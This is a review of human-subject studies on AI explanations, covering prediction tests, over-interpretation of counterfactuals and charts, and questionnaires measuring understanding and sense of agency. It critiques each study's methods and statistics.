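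The highlights still didn't help people predict. For a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, accuracy was 53 per cent without explanations and 55 per cent with them. For BERT, a neural language model, it was 57 per cent without explanations and between 56 and 61 per cent with four kinds of explanation. None of the differences was statistically significant. The result for the simple model is particularly discouraging because researchers often regard such models as understandable by design.

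In this experiment, highlights did not detectably improve the predictions of people who could already test the model by editing its input. Every group could edit, including those without explanations, so the result doesn't show that editing is useless. A hotel review also contains many words that might matter, and a person can try changing only a few of them. An applicant's file with six or seven numbers would be much easier to explore.

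### Explanations that language models give of their own answers

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. These are easier to read than weights and highlights, but they may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations are useful anyway. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that depend on unstated facts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, all well behind the models of 2026, answered the questions and explained their answers, either by reasoning beforehand or by justifying them afterwards.

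The test was a counterfactual simulation. A person, or another language model acting as a judge, saw a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicted how the model would answer the changed version. They then made the prediction again with the model's explanation of its original answer.

For the human part, 28 student volunteers worked on 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered. Each question had seven changed versions, including three that language models had written freely and four that followed fixed rules.

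| Changed question | People's accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flip: an "if" clause overturns an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Contextualisation: adds a relevant fact or two | 76% | 82% |
| Lexical substitution: replaces the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
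| Scalar adjustment: for example, "all" becomes "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain in accuracy was 2 points. Hong and Roth give no margin of error for it, but even if the roughly 700 answers in each round were independent, the standard error would be about 2.6 points. They state in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both models and humans. This overstates the result for humans, whose accuracy fell slightly on one kind of question, didn't change on another, and may not have risen at all overall. Their confidence in their ability to predict GPT-4 did rise, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

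Accuracy depended far more on the kind of question than on the explanation. Before anyone had seen an explanation, it ranged from 36 to 82 per cent across the kinds of question. People did worse than chance on presupposition flips, which suggests that they shared a mistaken idea of how GPT-4 handles hypothetical questions. A researcher could therefore conclude that people understand GPT-4 well by testing only scalar adjustments, or badly by testing only presupposition flips.

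### Why the model judges gained more

Explanations appeared to help the model judges a lot. Averaged over all conditions, the weaker judge (GPT-3.5 Turbo) gained about 31 points and the stronger one (GPT-4.1) about 15. Hong and Roth reasonably suggest that the stronger judge had less to gain because it already predicted well without explanations.

But people had to answer yes or no even if they had no idea, while the judges could decline to answer, which counted as a wrong answer. On questions written by GPT-4, for example, the weaker judge answered 57 per cent of them without an explanation and 91 per cent when it was given GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. Its overall accuracy rose from 48 to 81 per cent, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84 to 88 per cent, so the explanations mainly made it answer more often. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, its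 gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33. The same adjustment cuts the stronger judge's gain on these questions from 15 points to 7. Some of the detailed results also contain errors, with overall accuracy higher than the share of questions answered, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

The judges were poor stand-ins for people in other ways. On the questions that people had answered, the weaker judge made the same prediction as they did 60 per cent of the time without explanations and 59 per cent with them. The stronger judge agreed with people about 57 per cent of the time in both rounds, averaged over the seven kinds of question. Two random guesses would agree 50 per cent of the time. The language model that produced the freely written questions had been told to write ones whose answers it could confidently guess from the original answer, yet people scored between 46 and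 58 per cent on them. A person may not find it easy to predict what one language model can easily predict about another.

Hong and Roth also measured how often the judges repeated the model's original answer. Explanations usually made this less common. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the changed question, GPT-4's explanations cut repetition by 20 to 30 points. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but it may not be one, because the task was to predict the model, and a model that gets one question wrong may well repeat the mistake on the next. Repeating the original answer was also often correct, since the models kept it on 47 to 65 per cent of the changed questions, depending on the kind of change. Hase and Bansal avoid this problem by splitting their test evenly between changed and unchanged outputs, so that always repeating the original answer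 scores no better than guessing.

People's written reasons are more informative than the averages. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the changed question. They didn't help when the change involved a condition they hadn't discussed, and they sometimes misled people with a plausible but irrelevant detail. One participant read that carrying mail is less dangerous than certain other jobs and took this as a sign of how GPT-4 would judge police officers. A prediction score treats such an error the same whether the person read too much into the explanation or simply didn't know the answer.

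### Displays that move the score

Letting people interact with a display may matter more than the type of explanation on it. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed 199 people a model that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four grades, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others could only browse fixed examples. Half the displays also included a bar chart of how much each detail contributed to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the details the model considered.

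Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of two improved test scores would help an applicant more. Cheng and colleagues knew that people would assume good grades help, whatever the model did. So they hid the names of three of the fifteen details and asked questions that nobody could answer from common sense, such as what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70.

| Display | Average correct out of 12 |
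|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 |
| Fixed examples with bar chart | 6.0 |
| Changeable details | 6.9 |
| Changeable details with bar chart | 7.5 |

Based on the averages, changeable details improved scores by about 1.6 questions. Cheng and colleagues report about two, apparently because they grouped the control participants with those who saw fixed examples. The improvement is substantial either way, but people with changeable details spent about 11 minutes on the task, compared with 7 for those with fixed examples.

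Some of the improvement may not come from better understanding. The paper refers to time spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If the display was still available during the quiz, participants who could change an applicant's details could have entered those from the question and read off the answer. That would be a useful skill, but a different one from predicting the model unaided. Researchers who want to measure what people have learned should remove the display before the quiz.

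People who can change inputs also see more outputs, and this extra information may be what helps them. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of information from that of control. They had 64 students from technical subjects spend half an hour studying a classifier whose inputs were labelled only with letters. All the students could generate as many counterfactual explanations as they liked. Settings determined which inputs the explanations would change. These settings were fixed for one group, the computer varied them at random for another, and the students in the third group chose them.

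Control over the settings didn't improve understanding. The groups averaged 7.7, 7.7 and 7.4 out of 10 on questions about the classifier, and the students who chose their own settings found the task the most demanding and frustrating. This doesn't overturn the earlier result. The study had about 21 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and the scores were already high. The kind of control also differed, because Kölmel and colleagues let people change how the software generated explanations, whereas Cheng and colleagues let them change an applicant's details and see the resulting decision. Changing the applicant's details seems a much more direct way to learn what a model does.

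The model also affects the score. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict a model's price estimates for New York apartments. The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. By design, the two-input and eight-input versions gave the same estimates for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed in what they saw of the model, not in the quality of its advice.

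Showing people how a model works helps them predict its output only if they can do the calculation. People predicted best when they saw the formula with two inputs. The gap between the best and worst groups was $129,000, on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. But people who saw the formula with eight inputs predicted less accurately than the other groups combined. The researchers suspect that this group had too much to look at.

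### Is predicting a system the same as using it well?

Sceptics of these tests argue that the ability to predict a system and the ability to use it well can each exist without the other. The apartment study supports the claim that people can predict a system without using it well. Participants tried to predict the model's estimate of an apartment's sale price, saw the estimate, and then gave their own. The model's estimates for ordinary apartments were better than theirs, so they would have benefited from following it closely. Participants who saw the two-input formula could predict the model best, but they followed it no more closely than those who saw eight inputs and no formula.

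They were also no better at noticing the model's mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and valued the apartment at $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this estimate than people who couldn't, and those with the two-input formula valued the apartment at $1.48 million on average. The researchers had expected the opposite. They got the same result in a second experiment with prices scaled to the US median.

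The disadvantage of seeing the model's formula disappeared in a third experiment, in which people valued all the apartments themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula drew attention away from the apartment, and that making an estimate first drew it back. Their fourth experiment supports this. Without a prompt, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. When a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, everyone corrected the model more, and the disadvantage disappeared. The four experiments had 3,800 participants and hypotheses registered in advance, which makes this much stronger evidence than most studies in the field provide. But the participants were lay people who earned a flat fee, and an estate agent would probably have noticed the odd combination without a prompt.

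So being able to predict a model isn't sufficient for using it well, and it doesn't seem to be necessary for every use. In the hotel review study, one group had trained with highlighted words and a list of 40 telltale words, both from a simpler model that imitated BERT. They predicted BERT no better than people without explanations (56 against 57 per cent). But in the test, without those aids on screen, they changed its classification of 32 per cent of reviews, against 12 per cent for the group without explanations. Knowing a few words that push the model one way is enough to change its output, even for someone who can't work out the combined effect of all the words in a review. Arora and colleagues therefore recommend editing tasks for comparing explanations, and their own task revealed differences that didn't show up in the prediction scores.

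The loan officer has the model's estimate on his screen, so he doesn't need to predict it either. He needs to recognise the applications for which it is likely to be wrong, and he might learn to do that from a note about the model's record with short credit histories. A prediction test is at best an indirect measure of that skill.

The objection is much weaker for people who do have to predict the system. A manager deciding whether the model can approve small loans unsupervised has to anticipate decisions that nobody will check. The refused applicant has to judge whether paying off her car loan would change the decision before she spends $4,000 on it, which is the same task as in a counterfactual simulation test.

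## Testing what people read into an explanation

A prediction test shows whether people have learned something true about a system, but it can miss false beliefs they picked up along with it. Suppose the refused applicant's letter contains only the counterfactual: "If your debt payments had been 30 per cent of your income, we would have approved the loan." She may understand this sentence perfectly and also conclude that her debts were the main reason for the refusal, although the letter doesn't show whether they were.

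A researcher can catch this by asking her to mark two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot tell from this explanation". The letter supports the first: "With debt payments at 30 per cent of her income and everything else unchanged, the bank would have approved the loan." It neither supports nor refutes the second: "Her debt payments were the most important factor in the refusal."

The right answer to the second is "cannot tell". A counterfactual gives a change that would reverse the decision, but that change may not involve the input that contributed most to it. Even if her late payments had raised her risk more than her debts did, the software might have produced the same sentence, because she can reduce her debts but can't undo a late payment.

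Unsupported statements are harder to write than they seem, because readers must find them believable and the explanation must not settle whether they are true. For example, "At 40 per cent, the bank would still have refused her" is unsupported unless the letter makes clear that 30 per cent is the smallest change that would have worked. The test also needs false versions of the supported statements, so that people who agree with everything don't score well.

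### Clear explanations that people over-interpret

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave this kind of test to 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants read about a home health system that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index to classify people as at high or low risk of a disease. For 101 participants, the model was a logistic regression, which weights each measurement and adds up the results. For the other 99, it was a decision tree, which works like a flow chart. Both models are transparent, so the researchers could check that every explanation was accurate.

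Each participant saw four explanations, each for a different disease and patient. One was a chart of feature importance for the whole model. Another, a decision surface, showed how a patient's prediction would change as two measurements varied. The other two were a counterfactual and the full structure of the model. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one that it didn't, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For the counterfactual, the unsupported statement was that the two measurements it mentioned were the most influential of the seven.

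| Explanation | Correct on supported statement | Correct on unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Full model structure | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report. A person choosing at random among the three answers would be right 33 per cent of the time, so with three of the four explanations people did worse than chance at noticing that the answer wasn't there.

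People grasped the decision surface and feature importance explanations most easily and rated them the easiest to understand, but they also over-interpreted these two the most. Xuan and colleagues conclude that an accessible explanation can help people understand but also lead them to believe things it doesn't show.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. Participants did significantly better on unsupported statements with the counterfactual than with the other three explanations, but they did not do significantly worse with the two charts than with the full model structure, which they understood least. The pattern also did not hold across people. Participants who did well on supported statements were about as likely as the rest to over-interpret, and better-educated participants did somewhat better on both kinds of statement. The study does show that an explanation can be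 very clear and still leave most readers believing something it doesn't support. The decision surface would have looked successful if the test had included only supported statements.

### Misreading or guessing?

An applicant who answers "true" to the statement about her debts has good reason to. Inputs that can reverse a decision are often important, and she would be right, because her debts did add most to her estimated risk. If the test had offered only "true" and "false", her answer would show which way she guesses when forced to choose, but little about how she read the letter.

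Background knowledge can also make an unsupported statement look true. One statement about a feature importance chart was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart showed only how much each measurement mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the risk, but anyone who knows a little about diabetes might reasonably have agreed.

Offering "cannot tell" weakens the applicant's defence because she no longer has to guess. But people who do not understand the explanation may also choose it, and they get a mark for doing so when the statement is unsupported. This may partly explain why the counterfactual did well, since people found it harder to understand than either chart. Xuan and colleagues checked whether unconfident participants were choosing the option because they were unsure, and found that they chose it only slightly more often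 than average (1.95 times in eight statements, against 1.88). This suggests that people who were unsure throughout did not overuse it, but it is weaker evidence about people who were confused by only one explanation.

A better check is to count how often people choose "cannot tell" when it is wrong. The average participant chose it 1.88 times, and the figures in the table imply that only about 1.1 of those choices were correct. People therefore chose "cannot tell" for roughly 28 per cent of the unsupported statements and 19 per cent of the supported ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Researchers could also offer "I'm not sure" as a separate answer, so that people don't choose "cannot tell" just because they are unsure.

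Confidence ratings help because somebody who answers "true" with a confidence of 40 is probably guessing, while somebody at 90 seems to have read something into the explanation. In this study, average confidence was 72 on supported statements and 67 on unsupported ones. On supported statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On unsupported statements, people who were wrong were more confident than people who correctly declined to answer. That second difference was significant for feature importance and the full model structure, but not for the other two explanations. Where it was significant, it suggests that people who answered wrongly didn't think they were guessing.

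Even high confidence doesn't prove that someone holds a settled belief. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2023) analysed surveys that asked people the same factual questions twice, on subjects such as climate change and Covid-19 deaths. People who were completely certain of a correct answer the first time gave it an average probability of about 95 per cent the second time, while those who were completely certain of a wrong answer gave it about 75 per cent. Graham calls these wrong answers "miseducated" guesses, which people work out on the spot from related beliefs. A "don't know" option filters out blind guesses but not miseducated ones.

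That seems a fair description of the applicant's mistake. The bank should still be concerned, because an inference she makes on the spot may be all she has when she decides what to do next. Researchers who want to know how firmly people hold a misreading can ask again later. They can also train people to use the confidence scale first. In Graham's surveys, a 60-to-90-second exercise made wrong answers about 40 per cent more stable.

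Agreement between people can also show that they are reading something into an explanation, even in a test without a "cannot tell" option. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 graduates the reasoning that two language models had written while solving school maths problems. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a later sentence the model wrote. They were right 29 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But on half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time. Guesses would have been spread much more evenly, so people evidently shared some wrong ideas about how the model used its text. The test may exaggerate the problem, because removing a sentence can alter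 the wording of a later one without affecting the argument, and people were presumably following the argument.

### Where the misreadings come from

For *Explanation Navigator*, a 2026 follow-up to the study of 200 people, researchers interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. A model had given a fictional applicant, Alex, a score of 31, and he needed 50 to get a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw a feature importance chart, a counterfactual and a set of input–output curves, one at a time, and tried to answer the same four questions from each: which inputs had mattered most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if that input rose, and what he could change to reach 50. None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four.

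The interviewees were generally good at reading what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed and made up a rule about how the explanation worked. All nine used the shape of the curves to rank the inputs. One decided that Alex's rate of on-time payments had affected his score most, because its curve was the steepest. But a steep curve only shows that changing the rate would change the score. If Alex's rate was about average, it may have contributed little to his score of 31. Seven interviewees assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and four used the feature importance chart to predict what would happen if an input changed. Such rules are plausible and will often give the right answer, so people have little reason to question them.

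Giving people the missing information often didn't correct their misreadings. The researchers first put all three explanations, which together answered every question, on one screen. Interviewees tended to stick with a favourite, using the others to confirm what they already thought or ignoring them when they didn't fit. The researchers then provided a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. This made the information easier to get, but misreadings often persisted because the chatbot never pointed out that the first explanation couldn't answer the question. One person read the feature importance chart and still believed that the counterfactual identified the important inputs.

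Nine interviews are enough to show that this happens, but too few to estimate how often. Everyone also tried the remedies in the same order. By then they had defended their first answers aloud to an interviewer, and doing so may have made them slower to change their minds.

### Stating the limits and supplying what is missing

The researchers then ran an experiment with 316 people to test a different kind of chatbot. Each participant saw either feature importance charts or input–output curves, with one of three levels of help. One group got only the explanation and a short note about its purpose. A second group could ask a chatbot questions, and if the explanation couldn't answer a question, the chatbot said so and gave the reason. A third group used the full Navigator, which did the same and then showed an explanation that could answer the question.

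Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help | Feature importance, answerable questions | Feature importance, unanswerable questions | Curves, unanswerable questions |
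|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 68% | 29% | 16% |
| Limits stated | 79% | 50% | 34% |
| Limits stated, missing information supplied | 80% | 66% | 61% |

Stating the limits raised accuracy on unanswerable questions by 21 percentage points for feature importance and 18 for the curves. Also supplying the missing information added another 16 points for feature importance and 26 for the curves. All four gains were statistically significant. On answerable questions about feature importance, both chatbots raised accuracy by 12 or 13 points, with no significant difference between them. On answerable questions about the curves, the full Navigator raised accuracy by 13 points.

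Across all ten questions, the reported gains from stating the limits were 12 points for feature importance and 9 for the curves. With the full Navigator, the gains were 27 and 32 points. Two of the overall averages for feature importance are four or five points higher than the separate results imply, so the breakdown in the table is safer to rely on.

The comparison with the explanation alone somewhat favours the chatbots. Their users spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of ten, and were told to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show. This could have made them readier to choose "cannot tell", which was the right answer to six questions in ten. But choosing it more often regardless of the question would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions, and with feature importance those scores rose. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because the time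 and instructions were much the same. The experiment doesn't show whether supplying the missing information would have worked without stating the limits, because the researchers left out that condition based on the nine interviews.

People rated the full Navigator as more useful than the chatbot that only stated limits, for both kinds of explanation. With feature importance, people were less likely to find the explanation detailed enough when a chatbot told them only the limits than when they had no chatbot. Supplying the missing information reversed this. Neither chatbot significantly changed how easy people found the explanations. A designer who relied only on these ratings might therefore drop the statement of limits, even though it made people much better at recognising what they couldn't infer.

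Someone reading a bank's letter can't ask it questions, so its designers have to guess which misreading to prevent. If one stands out, a short note may be enough. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, on raising his salary. An AI system had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactuals, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. These participants were more willing to recommend such changes than people who saw only the prediction, although they didn't rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary.

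In a second experiment, some people also read a note explaining that the system and its explanations reflected correlations, not causes. Their recommendations fell to about the level of people who had seen no counterfactuals. The note nearly gave away the answer, and people saw it again before the questions, so its effect might not last. The loan applicant could also mistake a correlation for a cause, by taking her counterfactual as evidence that lower debt payments would make her less likely to default, when it shows only that they would change the model's estimate.

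Notes don't scale well, because every explanation leaves out far more than it contains. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each corrects the most likely misreading of the other. The two should overlap enough for people to connect them, but not so much that the second is redundant. For example, a counterfactual pairs well with feature importance for the same applicant, but badly with a ranking of features for the whole model, which she can't easily relate to her own case. The researchers have not tested the idea on users, and the interviews about Alex suggest that a second explanation won't be enough unless something also marks the limits of the first.

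For the refused applicant, that might take two more sentences after the counterfactual: "This is one change that would have led to approval, but you can't tell from it which factor counted most against you. Your debt payments counted most, adding nine points to your estimated risk, while your late payments added four."

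## Asking people how well they understand and how much control they feel

The bank can test whether applicants misread its letter, but it has to ask them whether they found the letter clear, and ask its loan officers whether they feel in charge of their decisions. A questionnaire can't replace the test, though, because people's ratings may not predict who answers correctly, as with Hase and Bansal's students.

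### Four questionnaires

Researchers can choose from several ready-made scales, in which people rate a set of statements and researchers combine the ratings into a score. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues wrote the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for people who have just used a system that explains itself (*Metrics for Explainable AI*, 2018; published in a journal as *Measures for explainable AI*, 2023). The System Causability Scale (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) measures how well an explanation helps somebody understand causes. Silva, Schrum and colleagues combined ideas from both scales with their own statements (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). For control, *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) measures people's general belief that they direct their own actions.

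| Questionnaire | Format | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8 statements, usually 5 points | "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail." |
| System Causability Scale | 10 statements, 5 points | "I was able to use the explanations with my knowledge base." |
| Silva and colleagues' survey | 30 statements, 7 points | "I could not figure out how the agent arrived at its suggestions." |
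| Sense of Agency Scale | 13 statements, 7 points | "I am in full control of what I do" |

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is still in use. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used all eight statements with minor wording changes, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) translated them into German. But the original evidence for the scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which statements belonged in it. Eight volunteers then used it to rate good explanations and deliberately bad ones, which were sparse and contained errors. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Eight five-point statements can total at most 40, so the volunteers must have answered a different version.

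Silva and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 286 people. Each person answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was right on nine of them. Each person saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. Counterfactuals had the highest average survey score, 177 out of 210, and tables of probabilities had the lowest, 145.

People who saw no explanations averaged 158, or more than five out of seven per statement, even though many of the statements were about "the explanations". They may have been rating the agent's suggestions or being agreeable. Either way, a high score on this survey doesn't show that people received any explanation.

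### What makes a scale sound

A single statement is a fragile measure, because one person may read "I understand how the model works" as a question about the chart in front of them and another as a question about the whole system. Averaging several statements about the same thing reduces the effect of such quirks. Researchers check that the statements belong together by calculating Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency:

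α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances ÷ variance of the total scores),

where k is the number of statements and variance measures how much people's answers differ. Suppose five applicants rate three statements about the bank's letter from 1 to 5.

| Applicant | "I understand the reason" | "The letter is clear" | "I could explain it to a friend" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
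| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 12.5 |

The three variances add up to 5, so alpha is 3 ÷ 2 × (1 − 5 ÷ 12.5) = 0.9. If the answers were unrelated, the variance of the totals would also be about 5 and alpha would be near zero. The variance is much higher here, at 12.5, because applicants who rate one statement highly tend to rate the others highly too.

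Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7, but three rewordings of the same sentence will produce a high alpha, and so will a long questionnaire. If the average correlation between statements is 0.3, alpha is about 0.56 with three statements and 0.93 with thirty. A high alpha also doesn't show what the statements measure. Five applicants who like their bank to different degrees could produce the same table even if none of them understood the letter.

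Factor analysis finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Tapal and colleagues expected their 13 statements to form one group, but the answers of 236 students fitted two better. One was about being in control and the other about feeling like an instrument or a robot. The two were only moderately related, so a person can score fairly high on both. Silva and colleagues used factor analysis to cut their survey to 14 statements in three groups: transparency, usability and simulatability. The groups' alphas were between 0.81 and 0.83, but the researchers left testing the short version on new people to later work.

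Questionnaire statements meant to measure different ideas sometimes get nearly the same answers. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people rated explanations of how a system identified fake reviews. Their satisfaction and understandability scores correlated at about 0.99, which means both scores measured the same thing. The researchers kept the scores separate because each was reliable and earlier work treats the ideas as distinct. Those are reasons to write better statements, but they don't justify reporting the two scores as separate findings.

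The last check is whether scores correlate with anything people do. Scores on the survey by Silva and colleagues correlated at 0.56 with trust in the agent, which another questionnaire measured, but at only 0.15 with the number of questions people got right, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. The number of right answers also depended on how often people followed the agent, so even this weak correlation isn't evidence about understanding.

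### Asking about control

The Sense of Agency Scale passes most of these checks. Its two parts have reasonable internal consistency. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, their scores on the two parts correlated with their earlier scores at 0.78 and 0.74. Other researchers have tested translations, for example in *Validation of the Italian Sense of Agency Scale* (December 2024) and *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)* (January 2026).

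But the scale is the wrong tool for comparing two AI systems. A loan officer may firmly believe that he is the author of his actions and still feel that the bank's software makes his decisions for him. Scores on the scale are stable, which makes them good for describing a person but unlikely to change when the bank redesigns his screen.

The Sense of Agency Rating Scale might be a better model. Psychologists developed it for hypnosis, and it concerns one specific experience. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues*, a virtual-reality study, used a general version with statements such as "I chose how to respond". *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the original scale as six questions about household robots, covering control, intention, predictability, free will, decisions and responsibility. The answers of 21 people had an alpha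 of 0.85.

Participants felt most in control of a robot they steered by remote control. In the researchers' model, ratings on a five-point scale were about 0.9 points lower for a robot that users programmed themselves, and about 1.9 to 2 points lower for both a fully autonomous robot and one that a stranger operated. So who instructs the robot seems to matter more than whether it acts by itself. However, the participants only imagined using the robots, and the alpha is a rough estimate because it comes from so few people.

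Two studies of generative AI had nearly opposite results for a similar design. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025), 12 people in Japan replied to formal emails in three ways: without AI, by writing a prompt for a draft, and by answering multiple-choice questions that the AI generated from the email. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they had written the replies and controlled the content. Both ratings were significantly lower when people answered questions than when they wrote prompts, although they could edit the draft either way.

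Yet they worked faster, found the task less demanding and were more satisfied. A designer would need to ask about both control and satisfaction to learn that people liked the system despite feeling less in control. Asking only about control might have led the designer to drop it.

Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, built a tool that asks people questions before it generates pictures, stories or videos. Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried it for half an hour and rated its effect from 1 (diminished) through 3 (no change) to 5 (augmented). The average ratings were 4.1 for agency, 3.9 for control, 3.2 for ownership and 2.8 for authorship (willingness to claim public credit). All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual tools.

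One possible reason for the difference is that the email system's questions replaced the prompt, while the creative tool's questions were added to it. The methods also differ, since the email writers had just used every version, while Wang and Pushkarna's participants compared the new tool with their memory of others and knew that colleagues had built it. When asked what agency meant to them, six participants mentioned control of the process, four control of decisions and three ownership, so they weren't all rating the same thing. Wang and Pushkarna's study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tool increases anyone's sense of agency.

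### When ratings rise and nobody checks why

Charts that explain a model are often hard to read, and a language model can describe them in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether these descriptions help. In August 2026 they showed 128 people seven charts, on topics such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards, both with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model gave similar results.

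The researchers did not test whether people understood the charts better, could spot a wrong prediction, or followed good advice more often than bad. They acknowledge this and accept that logical-sounding text might create an illusion of understanding. Without such tests, we can't tell whether the rise in trust is good or bad.

Some of the rise in perceived understanding may also have come from praise for the system. The researchers had told the language model to mention accuracy improvements from earlier studies where it could. The text for the circuit-board chart therefore reported that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone read the chart. Perceived understanding rose most in this scenario. A comparison text of the same length, with the same praise but no interpretation, would have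 shown how much the interpretation contributed.

Truss and colleagues also report that explanations seemed to raise trust by increasing understanding, because people who raised their rating of one tended to raise their rating of the other. But each concept was measured with a single statement, and people rated the two together after every chart, so someone who simply liked the text could have raised both ratings. The paper's alphas of 0.81 and 0.84 don't rule this out, since they show only that people answered the same statement consistently across the seven charts.

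### The gap between feeling and performance

People often think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, and notice only when they have to use the knowledge. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, most people would say they know how a zip works until someone asks them to describe it step by step. Explanations of AI can strengthen the illusion. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen explanations of individual decisions overrated their understanding of the system, and lowered their ratings after a test.

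Researchers can look for the illusion by asking people the same questions before and after a test. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, did this with 271 people and a system that recommends restaurants to groups of friends. After six training examples, participants rated two statements from 1 to 7, including "I can predict how the model will behave." They then did two tasks on predicting a recommendation, two on what would change it and two on spotting errors, and rated the statements again.

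People rated their own understanding lower after the tasks, although the ratings still averaged 5.5, and they got 72 per cent of the tasks right. Explanations, whether in words alone or with a chart, did not significantly raise either measure. The method of combining the friends' ratings affected both measures. People did better on the tasks when the system chose the restaurant whose lowest rating was highest than when it counted ratings above 3. They felt they understood better when it added up all the ratings than when it counted those above 3.

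A fall in ratings shows that the tasks made people less sure of themselves. It doesn't show how overconfident they had been, because 5.5 out of 7 and 72 per cent are on different scales. The bank could instead ask each officer how many of the six tasks he expects to get right. If he expects five and gets three, he has overestimated himself by two. If he guesses four after the test, before seeing his score, taking the test has halved his error. Some officers should do an unrelated task between the two guesses, to show how far people lower their estimates just because they are asked twice.

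The choice of tasks also affects how much overconfidence a study finds. Waterschoot and Tintarev's participants were right on about 86 per cent of the error-spotting tasks but only 53 per cent of those about what would change a recommendation. Using only the error-spotting tasks would have shown less overconfidence, partly because people could get half of them right by guessing.

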